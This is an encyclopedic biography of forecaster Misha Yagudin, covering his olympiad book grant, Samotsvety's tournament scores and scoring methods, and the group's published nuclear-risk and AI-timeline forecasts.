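# The career of Misha Yagudin, forecaster and co-founder of Arb Research

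## Who is Misha Yagudin, and how did he come to this work?

Misha (Mikhail) Yagudin is a forecaster who runs Arb Research, a small research consultancy. He also helped to start Samotsvety, a group that competes in forecasting tournaments and publishes probability estimates on questions such as nuclear war and advanced AI. He came to this work through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, the ways of doing the most good. The datable points of his career are few:

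- 2019: he seeks money, on behalf of the group EA Russia, to give books to contestants at two mathematics olympiads.
- 2020: he competes on the forecasting platform CSET-Foretell with Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. The EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* entry, on the movement's main discussion site, names the three of them as Samotsvety's principal founders.
- 2021: he founds Arb Research with Gavin Leech.
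- May 2023: his profile on Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page, last updated that month, has him running Arb.

No known primary source gives his education. On his own EA Forum profile Yagudin lists one interest, forecasting, and no biography.

### What forecasters do, and how to score them

A forecaster assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question about the future. The platform that posts the question specifies in advance when it closes and what will count as a "yes", to prevent disputes about the result. Yagudin's forecasts on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly CSET-Foretell, included whether Nvidia would acquire the chip designer Arm by 31 March 2022, whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022, and how large US trade in goods with China would be that year.

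The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. For a yes-or-no question,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone had given the Nvidia deal a 20% chance. The deal collapsed, so the score is $(0.2 - 0)^2 = 0.04$. Someone who had said 70% would have scored 0.49. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some platforms add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures.)

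The squaring has a useful consequence, which is that shading a forecast does not pay. If a forecaster really believes the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, the score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. Exaggerating for effect makes the expected score worse, and so does hedging towards the middle. What the score can't do on its own is separate skill from easy questions. Anyone can get close to zero by forecasting that the sun will rise, so a comparison between two forecasters means little unless they answered the same questions.

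Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gives the title "Superforecaster" to people for an unusually accurate record, though the word is often used for anyone good at forecasting. Samotsvety identifies several of its members as Superforecasters in the company's sense, but its entry for Yagudin doesn't mention the title.

Much of the interest in forecasting within effective altruism comes from a concern with existential risk, which *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes as the ways humanity can go prematurely extinct or lose its long-term potential. People who want to devote money or careers to reducing such risks need some idea of how likely each one is, without a run of past cases to judge from. Yagudin's first project on the public record was related to the same concerns, though it involved no forecasting.

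### The olympiad books

In early 2019 Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations from which volunteer managers recommend grants they expect to improve humanity's long-term prospects. He asked for $28,000 to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at two competitions for school pupils: the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Saint Petersburg. The book is a very long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which Harry Potter approaches magic as a scientist would. The organisers were to give a copy to every contestant, about 200 in Kyiv and 450 in Saint Petersburg, although the project's title mentioned only "winners".

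Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the recommendation, assessed the case by asking how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are the right people to give it to, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

Habryka based his answer to the first question on what he had observed of readers and on his views about how to train people to reason. He was surest about the second. He thought mathematics olympiads select strongly for intelligence and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that contestants are young enough that most have not yet chosen a university or a career. He had been to several events run by SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted pupils, and liked the altruism and ambition there. When a commenter asked why the money should go to mathematics rather than science or engineering, he added that SPARC and its European counterpart,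 ESPR, could take in pupils who had become interested through the book. He also thought mathematical skill carried over to technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Many of the recipients would be minors, but he was somewhat reassured that Yagudin was working through the olympiads, which have long experience of safeguarding.

The third question was about Yagudin himself. Habryka did not know him, knew little about the team and had received no strong endorsement of either. He called this "the weakest link in the argument". He went ahead anyway because the project was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the same book, and because he saw little that could go badly wrong.

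That Russian printing is the most likely cause of confusion between Mikhail Yagudin and Mikhail Samin, who launched a crowdfunding campaign for what was almost certainly the same edition. Samin counts 21,000 three-volume copies, or 63,000 books, and he also gave printed copies to thousands of winners of olympiads in mathematics, physics and computer science. The two men share a first name, and their projects involved the same book and the same kind of recipient, but Yagudin's was about a thirtieth of the size and served two international contests.

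The recommendation drew well over a hundred comments on the EA Forum, where the fund's managers had posted the whole round of grants. Some of the sharpest were about the Harry Potter books, especially their cost, which came to about $43 per contestant in the request. Yagudin replied that this was an upper bound, because he had not known the price of on-demand printing when he applied. The book is about 2,000 pages long, so each set for Kyiv would have four hardback volumes. He now expected those sets to cost $34 to $40 each, with a lower price for the larger Saint Petersburg order. (At $34 to $40 each, 650 sets would cost $22,100 to $26,000, somewhat under the budget.) He also noted that printing only the opening chapters would save money but make the prize less prestigious. Several commenters preferred that option, because four thick volumes might put off a teenager who would have been drawn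 in by a slim booklet. Habryka leaned towards the full set, because it felt like a real prize and its owner could lend it to friends. Yagudin said that there was no time to experiment for the Kyiv event but that he would weigh the advice for Saint Petersburg.

One critic went further and argued that the grant fell short of effective altruism's own standard of evidence. If the aim was to bring gifted pupils into the movement, the critic questioned giving them a novel that hardly mentions it. *Doing Good Better* and *The Life You Can Save*, two introductions to effective altruism, are far cheaper, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer is free online. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the critic thought these pupils needed the lesson less than almost anyone. The critic was also disturbed to read that EA Russia had "oral agreements" with the olympiads before it had any money, and wondered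 whether the grant would just replace funds that the group already held.

The last of these complaints rested on a misunderstanding, for which Yagudin took the blame. His group had asked the organisers whether they would like the books as prizes if a sponsor came forward, but it had made no promises and the organisers weren't expecting anything. He added that he had not approached them as an effective altruist because he was "mindful of the reputational risks".

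He defended the choice of book mostly on practical grounds. He agreed that the other titles had more to do with effective altruism, but did not think the olympiads would have accepted them as prizes. The organisers he had contacted had read *Methods of Rationality*, and he believed this was largely why they were willing to give out anything at all. He shared the worry that the novel had too little to do with effective altruism, and hoped to make up for it with a leaflet and the link to SPARC and ESPR. Other commenters saw this as an advantage, because they did not want teenagers recruited into a movement and preferred a book that might help them think for themselves.

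Yagudin also gave his own reason for aiming at this group, which was that solving AI alignment seemed to require breakthroughs. He cited a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that IMO gold medallists are 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as PhD graduates of the ten leading US programmes. This is decent evidence that olympiads find exceptional mathematicians, but much weaker evidence for the project, because most of the 650 recipients would not be gold medallists and the study has no bearing on whether a novel changes what a gifted mathematician chooses to work on.

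The critic's main objection was that nobody had shown this to be a better use of $28,000 than the alternatives. Habryka replied that other commenters had mostly answered it. One had argued that the novel helps some readers think more clearly, while none of the suggested introductions to effective altruism does. Habryka also thought the other books would be less effective at this. Yagudin's replies establish only the narrower point that a cheaper book was probably not an option at these two events. Habryka held that fund managers should back what they judge most effective even when they can't explain all their reasons, and he conceded that his write-up might not convince a complete outsider. The recommendation depended on one manager's judgment, as he had said from the start.

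The Long-Term Future Fund never paid Yagudin the $28,000. Its managers could only recommend grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that handled the money, had to approve each one. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report lists the $28,000 among the recommendations that did not go through, and explains that a private donor chose to fund the project before the Centre had decided whether to approve the grant.

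There is no known public account of how many sets of books the team printed, how many reached contestants in either city, or what the contestants thought of them. This may be partly because of how the project was funded. Habryka had said that the fund lacked the time for proper follow-up and that he expected to review past grants when their recipients applied again, but someone else paid for this project, so such a review would not normally cover it.

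### The Research Scholars Programme

Yagudin is also associated with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), though the evidence for this is even thinner. FHI was an Oxford University research group, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It did much to turn existential risk into a field of research, and by Sandberg's account it had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

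The Research Scholars Programme began in 2018 under Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to Sandberg, FHI kept finding its job applicants too narrow in their interests, and it meant the programme to remedy that by letting promising young researchers work there for two years. FHI described it on its *Research Scholars Programme* page as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". Scholars received a salary throughout and had to live in the UK.

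Scholars decided how to spend most of their time. Four times a year they could join a six-week project cycle, working under a supervisor on one research question they had picked. The second year included a major project of three to six months that was supposed to produce something tangible. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed their progress every quarter with an advisory board they had chosen. Scholars could run workshops, build software or advise governments instead of doing academic research, as long as they chose their projects by thinking first about the long-term consequences.

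Applicants submitted a CV, a covering letter and a statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words listing questions they were curious about and projects they thought valuable. They then developed two of the projects and described their biggest concerns about each. Those who got through did a trial task and then an interview. Most successful applicants had a technical degree, but FHI treated this as a soft requirement and looked for people who were curious, quantitative and willing to start things unprompted.

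Some of the programme's scholars worked on forecasting. The work FHI says it is proud of includes Foretold, an open-source platform where users forecast with full probability distributions, and EpidemicForecasting.org, which combined epidemic models with human forecasts to advise governments on COVID-19. The programme would have suited a forecaster like Yagudin, but that isn't evidence that he took part.

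No known page by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Yagudin or a colleague confirms that he was a research scholar there, or gives his dates or the subject of his work. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* names eight of the first ten scholars to leave, and leaves out two who did not want their plans made public. Yagudin is not among the eight, but the page covers only that first group, so his absence is weak evidence either way. His Samotsvety profile mentions Arb Research and his forecasting results, but no post at Oxford.

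## How did Samotsvety begin, and how accurate has it been?

The public record of Yagudin's forecasting is much fuller, because the platform where he competed published a score for every question he answered. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, first ran the platform as Foretell. It later moved to the University of Maryland as INFER and then to RAND, a research organisation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed and is now a read-only archive.

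Users could form teams, and the rules in INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) allowed team-mates to discuss a question privately and compare their combined forecast with the crowd's. In the only known first-hand account of how Samotsvety began, a single sentence, Lifland says that he, Yagudin and Sempere started the group by predicting as a team on Foretell. He does not explain how the three met or whose idea it was. The story that the group began as a Slack channel comes from an aggregator site, and no known first-hand source supports it. Samotsvety is also the name of a Soviet band, which the group jokes about on its home page.

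The founders then invited people with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open, with a few from INFER and Metaculus. They also added some strong forecasters they knew socially, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. Of the eleven members who gave forecasts on AI in September 2022, Lifland counted five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. The group now lists sixteen members. Recruits include Molly Hickman, who had come eighth in Foretell's first season, and Juan Cambeiro, who won a COVID-19 forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

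Yagudin was a forecaster on the original team and helped write some of the group's reports, but there is no known account of who recruited its members or ran its meetings. Sempere's page *Forecasting* has a line of Yagudin's as its epigraph: "Magic ball tell us all."

### How the platform kept score

Because its users did not all answer the same questions, the platform ranked them by relative Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, define this as the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's. Below zero is better than the crowd. A season's total builds up as follows:

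1. For each day, take the squared error of the forecaster's current forecast. A forecast stands until its owner changes it.
2. Subtract the crowd's squared error for the same day.
3. Add up these daily differences and divide by the number of days the question was open. Days before the first forecast contribute nothing.
4. Add the results for all the season's questions.

In symbols,

$$R = \sum_j \frac{1}{T_j} \sum_t \left[ B_j(t) - C_j(t) \right]$$

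where $T_j$ is the number of days question $j$ was open, $B_j(t)$ and $C_j(t)$ are the forecaster's and the crowd's scores on day $t$, and the inner sum covers only the days when the forecaster had a forecast in place.

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and ends in "no", with the crowd at 40% throughout. A forecaster who enters 10% on day 51 scores $0.1^2 - 0.4^2 = -0.15$ a day relative to the crowd for half the question's life, which comes to −0.075. Entering the same 10% on the first day would have scored −0.15. The total therefore depends not only on being right but also on forecasting early, answering many questions, and finding questions where the crowd is wrong. If the crowd is at 5% on something that doesn't happen, even a forecast of 0% beats it by only 0.0025.

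Sempere and Lawsen prove that if the crowd's score is the average of everyone's individual scores, a forecaster who knows nothing can always match or beat it by entering the crowd's average forecast. If two other forecasters say 20% and 80%, their scores average 0.34 whatever happens, while the copier, at 50%, gets 0.25 (lower is better).

### The team's results

Samotsvety finished first among the teams in each of the first two seasons, but it has published two sets of figures for 2021:

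| Season | Samotsvety | Second team | "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021, as of September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 |
| 2021, current figures | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The middle row is from Samotsvety (2022), an older copy of the group's results page. Neither version of the page explains why the figures changed. The older totals were not yet final, because the platform was still scoring questions from the 2021 season long after they appeared (four of Yagudin's closed between December 2022 and September 2023). But his scores on those four add up to only −0.086, and it is unknown whether late questions account for the whole difference.

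The group won by a wide margin on either set of figures, but the ratio of its score to the runner-up's doesn't measure relative accuracy. A caption to the older 2021 figures called the team "a bit more than twice as good" as the runner-up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander quoted a similar line from the group and called the margin "absolutely obscene". A score of zero means level with the crowd, so the ratio becomes very large when the runner-up is close to zero. By the same arithmetic, Samotsvety was nearly fifteen times as good as the second team in 2020. A team with the same edge per question could also double its total by answering twice as many questions.

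### Yagudin's own scores

Samotsvety says Yagudin placed 7th in the first season of the RAND Forecasting Initiative and 3rd in the second. His scores support the first ranking. His fifteen scores for 2020 add up to −0.587, which put him just ahead of Hickman, who placed 8th with −0.529. The initiative ranked 152 people that season.

He beat the crowd on thirteen of the fifteen questions, but two of them made up about two-thirds of his total. One was whether Microsoft would announce a deal to buy TikTok's US service (−0.239), and the other was whether private messages from a hack of Twitter would leak (−0.150). Without the TikTok question he would have finished behind Hickman. His worst result, 0.077, was on the share of software engineering jobs that would allow remote work.

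The 3rd place in 2021 is less secure. In September 2022 the group put its three founders at 1st, 3rd and 4th, and Hickman at 2nd, which is consistent with Yagudin in 3rd. The current version puts members at "1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th", and the individual profiles assign the first three of those places to Lifland, Sempere and Hickman. That leaves 5th for Yagudin, although his profile still has him 3rd. Most likely he was third in September 2022 and slipped as the remaining questions closed. (This isn't the only conflict. The group has its founders at 5th, 6th and 7th for 2020, while Lifland's profile has him first in both seasons.)

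His all-time rank has probably fallen too. He was third on 15 September 2022, when Samotsvety members held the top four places. By early 2024, Lifland was first, Sempere was second and Hickman was in the top three.

Twenty of his scores on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, on questions that closed between January 2022 and September 2023, show the same pattern as his first season. He beat the crowd on seventeen of them, and his total across all twenty was −0.972. He did best on Nvidia's failed purchase of Arm (−0.195) and on whether the United States would have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022 (−0.165), and worst on two questions about visas for technology workers. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or lower per question. Yagudin averaged −0.039 in 2020 and −0.049 on these twenty, close to that mark. Four of the twenty were questions on Chinese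 military action where he could gain very little.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), which drew 174 forecasters, was one of the three questions on which he did worse than the crowd. His score of 0.022 was only slightly worse. But Samotsvety reached 4th place on Insight Prediction, a betting site, through one large bet that the invasion would happen. The group's success on that event is therefore not evidence of Yagudin's own accuracy.

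Yagudin's Brier score on Good Judgment Open is 0.185, against a median of 0.275. (This site uses the doubled form of the score, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would earn 0.5.) The ratio of the two, 0.67, is the third-lowest among the twelve members who report one, but each member answered different questions, so their ranking means little. Beating the median forecaster by a third is a good result, but beating the crowd's combined forecast is harder, because it usually does better than most of the people in it.

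### Playing for points

Sempere and Lawsen's paper also uses Yagudin as an example of what can go wrong. He commented on a Foretell question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points," he wrote. He added that a negative answer would probably take five years to arrive, and that by then he wouldn't care about his Foretell predictions. Sempere and Lawsen took this to mean that he had stopped reporting his true probabilities. They disclosed in a footnote that one of them was on a team with him but did not fully share his "amoral maximizing perspective".

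The Brier score rewards honesty, but averaging it over a question's life can undo this even for someone who cares about every point. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question with a 10% chance of ending in "yes" after two weeks, which otherwise ends in "no" after a year. If the answer is "yes", those two weeks are the whole life of the question and a high forecast earns full credit. If it is "no", they are only two weeks out of 52, and the forecaster can drop to 0% for the rest. The expected score for entering $p$ in the first two weeks is

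$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{2}{52} \, p^2$$

and it is lowest at about $p = 0.74$. Someone who believes 10% does best by entering 74%.

The antitrust question was similar, since a lawsuit could resolve it at any time but a "no" had to wait until 2025. It closed in September 2023, when the government sued Amazon, and Yagudin got his points, scoring −0.109. His comment shows his motive but not the probability he entered, and the question accounts for about a ninth of his combined score on the twenty questions above. It does little damage to his record, but it is a reason to treat leaderboard positions as partly a measure of how hard people tried to climb the leaderboard.

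### Is the group better than superforecasters?

Lifland has claimed more for Samotsvety than the leaderboards show. In September 2022 he ranked sources of forecasts on existential risk from AI by how far he would defer to them, and put Samotsvety's combined forecasts above those of superforecasters. He admitted he was biased but said he was pretty confident from personal experience. When a reader asked whether he meant only AI, he said he meant it more generally and offered two kinds of evidence.

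The better evidence came from INFER, where Lifland, Yagudin and Sempere held three of the top four places and no superforecaster had done better. The other evidence was that Lifland had twice said in advance that superforecasters were wrong. They gave an 84% chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine, while he gave 55%. They also gave a 14% chance that the US seven-day figure for COVID-19 cases would pass 140,000 during the Delta wave, and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. The figure peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called the COVID-19 case weak evidence, though he thought 2% had been far too low.

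A commenter who had followed COVID-19 closely found the Delta question "extremely easy" and therefore suspected that it was unrepresentative. Anyone looking for cases where even an elite group's consensus is obviously wrong can probably find some, so a fair test would compare records on questions chosen beforehand. Another commenter, a superforecaster, agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question in depth. This commenter thought Samotsvety was close to ideal in that respect, but noted that it was less diverse than Good Judgment or Metaculus and used simpler methods to combine forecasts.

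Lifland agreed that a comparison on pre-registered questions would be great and said he'd be excited to see a tournament. He pointed out that most superforecaster predictions are private, which makes their overall record hard to judge. He also denied having searched widely for mistakes, saying he had looked at the public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years and that it showed only about five predictions at a time. He added that if the Delta question was easy, that surely counted against the people who got it wrong, and the first commenter conceded this.

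The two examples are weak evidence. On Ukraine, Lifland also thought an invasion less likely than not, so he was only less wrong, and on a single question. INFER is better evidence because it covers many questions, but it compares the three founders only with the superforecasters who took part, and forecasters could raise their totals through effort as well as judgement. It also provides no evidence about the thirteen members who joined later, eight of whom don't fit the comparison because they are superforecasters themselves. There is no known head-to-head tournament between the two groups. Samotsvety's founders were clearly among the best forecasters on one platform, but nobody has shown that the group as a whole is better than superforecasters.

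### The Upstart report, and what came next

In October 2021 Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote a report for Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending and was interested in forecasting methods, particularly prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The report is mostly about markets that a company runs among its own staff. When Samotsvety published it that December, the three suggested that effective altruist organisations could use it to decide which forecasting methods to adopt, "if any", and that some of their concerns might also apply to public platforms. The report is the earliest known case of the three founders advising a company together. The group later published estimates of nuclear risk, starting in March 2022, and of AI risk, starting that September.

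The founders have since pursued separate careers. Sempere wrote a monthly forecasting newsletter and worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where he did a lot of work related to Squiggle, a programming language for quick probability estimates. He has also advised philanthropic funders, and later joined Sentinel, which tries to detect and prevent emerging catastrophes. Lifland went into AI safety research and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Yagudin ran Arb Research.

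Samotsvety had reduced its participation on INFER by September 2022, though it was still in first place for that year. Its most recent post, which is also its last known public forecast, is from October 2024, when seven members estimated the chances of catastrophes that could each kill more than a million people in a year. The group has not announced that it has disbanded. In 2026 its home page still invites consulting requests, and Sempere still calls it "my forecasting group".

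## What has he forecast and argued about nuclear war and AI?

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety published a forecast to help people decide whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that a person in London would die within a month because of a nuclear explosion there. The eight forecasters were five members of the group (Yagudin, Sempere, Lifland, Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro) and three outsiders with good forecasting records. Yagudin and Lifland also helped Sempere write up the results.

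There is no track record of nuclear wars to consult, so the group split the question into four steps, each assuming that the ones before it had happened:

1. Russia and NATO have a nuclear exchange that kills at least one person in the next month: 0.067%.
2. A nuclear weapon hits central London: 18%.
3. Someone who follows events closely fails to get out beforehand: 25%.
4. Someone still in London dies: 78%.

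Multiplying these gives

$$0.00067 \times 0.18 \times 0.25 \times 0.78 \approx 0.000024$$

or 24 micromorts, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. The group thought that leaving would cost most people more than this in lost work and hassle, so it did not recommend it.

The eight forecasters' estimates of the risk ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a more than millionfold difference. Without the highest and lowest, the range was 7 to 61.

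To combine such forecasts, the group drops the highest and the lowest and takes the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the combined forecast $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose five people give probabilities of 3%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 90%. Dropping the 3% and the 90% leaves odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 2/3. The cube root of their product, 2/81, is about 0.291, which converts back to a probability of 0.291/1.291, or about 22.6%. A plain average of all five would be 33.6%, largely because of the 90% forecast. Using odds also gives the group a consistent answer whether it asks if the event will happen or if it won't.

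A single forecast close to zero can lower a geometric mean a lot. With all eight forecasters included, the London figure was 3.1 micromorts. Dropping the extremes raised the headline number almost eightfold, more than most of the disagreements about nuclear strategy could have.

### An expert's objection

The main published criticism came later that month from J. Peter Scoblic, a senior fellow at the think tank New America who had worked on the New START arms control treaty for the US Senate. He went through the steps and gave his own numbers, with heavy caveats:

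| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit | 18% | 65% |
| Unable to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| Death if still there | 78% | 78% |
| Overall risk | 0.00241% | 0.037% |

His total is about 370 micromorts, fifteen times the group's. He reached the first figure differently, by estimating a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear.

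Scoblic objected most to the 18% estimate. It implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would end without a strike on London, and strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control escalation once a nuclear weapon had been used. Russian and American plans both treat political leadership as a target, which puts capitals at risk. He also noticed that the group had credited "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War but linked to an article on the Moscow–Washington hotline, which dates from 1963. Finally, he thought that measuring the risk of nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours made it sound trivial and could lead policymakers to neglect it.

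A reply signed "Misha and Nuño" attributed the gap to evacuation and the baseline estimate of nuclear risk. They expected their readers to leave early, on triggers chosen in advance, which accounted for a factor of about three. For the baseline, an earlier analysis by Luisa Rodríguez had put the chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange at 0.38% a year by taking the arithmetic mean of several estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%, and they thought that starting from this figure could lower Scoblic's forecast by a further factor of 1.5 to 3.

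Scoblic accepted part of both points. He had pictured people trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun, and he agreed that the lower baseline would reduce his estimate slightly. But with both corrections, his estimate is still two to four times the group's. Replacing his 70% with 25% reduces his total to about 130 micromorts, and dividing that by 1.5 to 3 gives 44 to 88. Neither correction addresses the largest single difference, which is over whether London would be hit.

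In a separate comment on that step, Samotsvety argued that a nuclear exchange could end as a one-off accident, stay within Ukraine, stay within Europe or spread further, and that someone with no idea which would happen should give each a 25% chance rather than start from 50%. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who listed "one battlefield", "one region" and "all of Ukraine" separately would make containment look likelier without having learned anything. He was right, so the 18% has to rest on a judgement about how leaders would behave in a kind of war nobody has fought.

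### The October update

By the autumn Russia was losing ground and its threats had grown louder. Sempere and Yagudin (2022), in *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022*, published new forecasts from seven people, of whom Yagudin was one. This time the chain began with Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine:

| Event | Up to a month per step | Up to a year per step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
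| If so, nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The seven still disagreed widely. Samotsvety (2022) listed every forecast, and those for Russian nuclear use within a month ran from 0.1% to 27%. Forecasts for a strike on London within a month of the war spreading ran from 0.2% to 99.85%. The group also directly estimated the chance that a weapon would hit London in October at 0.066%, about three times what the chain implied. The direct estimate should have been lower than the chain's, because the chain allowed up to a month for each step and the direct question allowed one month for all of them. The group corrected an averaging error the day after publication, and two weeks later added that the numbers already seemed a bit out of date.

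It advised staying for now but leaving major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. Russia did not use one over the following year. This slightly favours the forecasters who gave low probabilities, but one non-event is not enough to judge whether a 16% forecast was good.

Newspapers and broadcasters reported both forecasts, sometimes inaccurately. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* page quotes WIRED and El País, which reported the London risk in micromorts, and CNN, which gave 0.8% as the chance of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023. According to a footnote on the page, 0.8% was the group's annualised figure for any deadly nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The Epoch Times reported that a physicist who put the chance of worldwide nuclear war at one in six had cited "a 16 percent estimate" from Sempere and Yagudin. Their 16% was for Russian use of nuclear weapons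 in Ukraine, and they gave 1.6% for a nuclear conflict that spread further.

The group made the same kind of mistake with Scoblic's numbers. In the October post, the group reported his 5% as the chance of a deadly nuclear exchange within a month, but he had given it as the chance of a conventional war within a year. This made his implied risk to London look about fifty times higher than it was.

In *All of Misha_Yagudin's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his EA Forum posts, Yagudin told one sceptical reader that it was right to be suspicious of the nuclear estimates. The group had shown its reasoning so that people could adjust it. He found some of the outlying forecasts implausible himself, but he was reluctant to dismiss outliers because he had sometimes forecast 10 to 30% when the crowd was near zero. He added that he had sometimes been wrong, too. He also said the group had left out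 how much good a person could expect to do after a war that had destroyed London.

### Forecasts about AI

In September 2022 Lifland surveyed eleven members, again including Yagudin, about AI. Two of the questions followed from his review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill about obligations to future generations. The other three came from the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Samotsvety (2022) published the combined answers, using the same method as in March:

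| Question | All eleven | Five new to EA | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before the relevant kind of AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

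In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend take power from humanity. The "relevant kind of AI", a term from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, means systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand their own strategic position. Transformative AI (TAI) changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The FTX Foundation used artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. The last two questions have no conditions, so an earlier catastrophe would count as a "no".

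Lifland calculated the second column to reduce concerns about in-group bias. Most of these five forecasters had barely come across effective altruism before they joined. They thought takeover much less likely than the whole group did but transformative AI slightly more likely, so they differed over how dangerous the technology would be, not whether it would arrive. This is a weak check because dropping the highest and lowest of five forecasts leaves only three, and the members had gone through Carlsmith's report together over several weekly meetings.

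One reader pointed out that 25% was about ten times the figure implied by Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lifland replied that Metaculus rewards quick forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. That may be a good reason to discount Metaculus, but it doesn't show that 25% is right, and the group's own successes came mostly on questions that resolved within a year.

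Four months later, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published new estimates in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* at the request of Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The average of eight forecasts was a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average dates were 2026 for a 10% chance of AGI, 2041 for 50% and 2164 for 90%. The individual dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060.

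In September the group had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, but now it gave about 50% by 2041. Samotsvety (2023) attributed the change to direct experience with the latest AI systems and to more time spent thinking, including about whether its members had mostly heard arguments from one side. Some forecasters still gave weight to simple statistical rules that estimate the chance of a first success from how long people have been trying. But overall the group had moved towards asking how AI would develop year by year, and whether something like a war over Taiwan would slow it down.

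Part of the shift may come from the new definition of AGI. A system now had to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges tried hard to expose it and its human rival was in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. A commenter objected that AI might transform the economy long before it could pass such a test, or pass it without much economic effect. Yagudin agreed that the definition was imperfect and said the forecasters had been told to follow it "in spirit" to avoid edge cases. The commenter thought this was fair but still doubted that AGI was a single thing to forecast.

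Yagudin has published no personal estimate for any of these questions. The September results give only averages and ranges, and the January table labels the forecasters by number. He wrote that he had privately recorded some "soft expectations" about the next generation of large language models but did not intend to share them on the forum. He encouraged other members to privately record theirs too.

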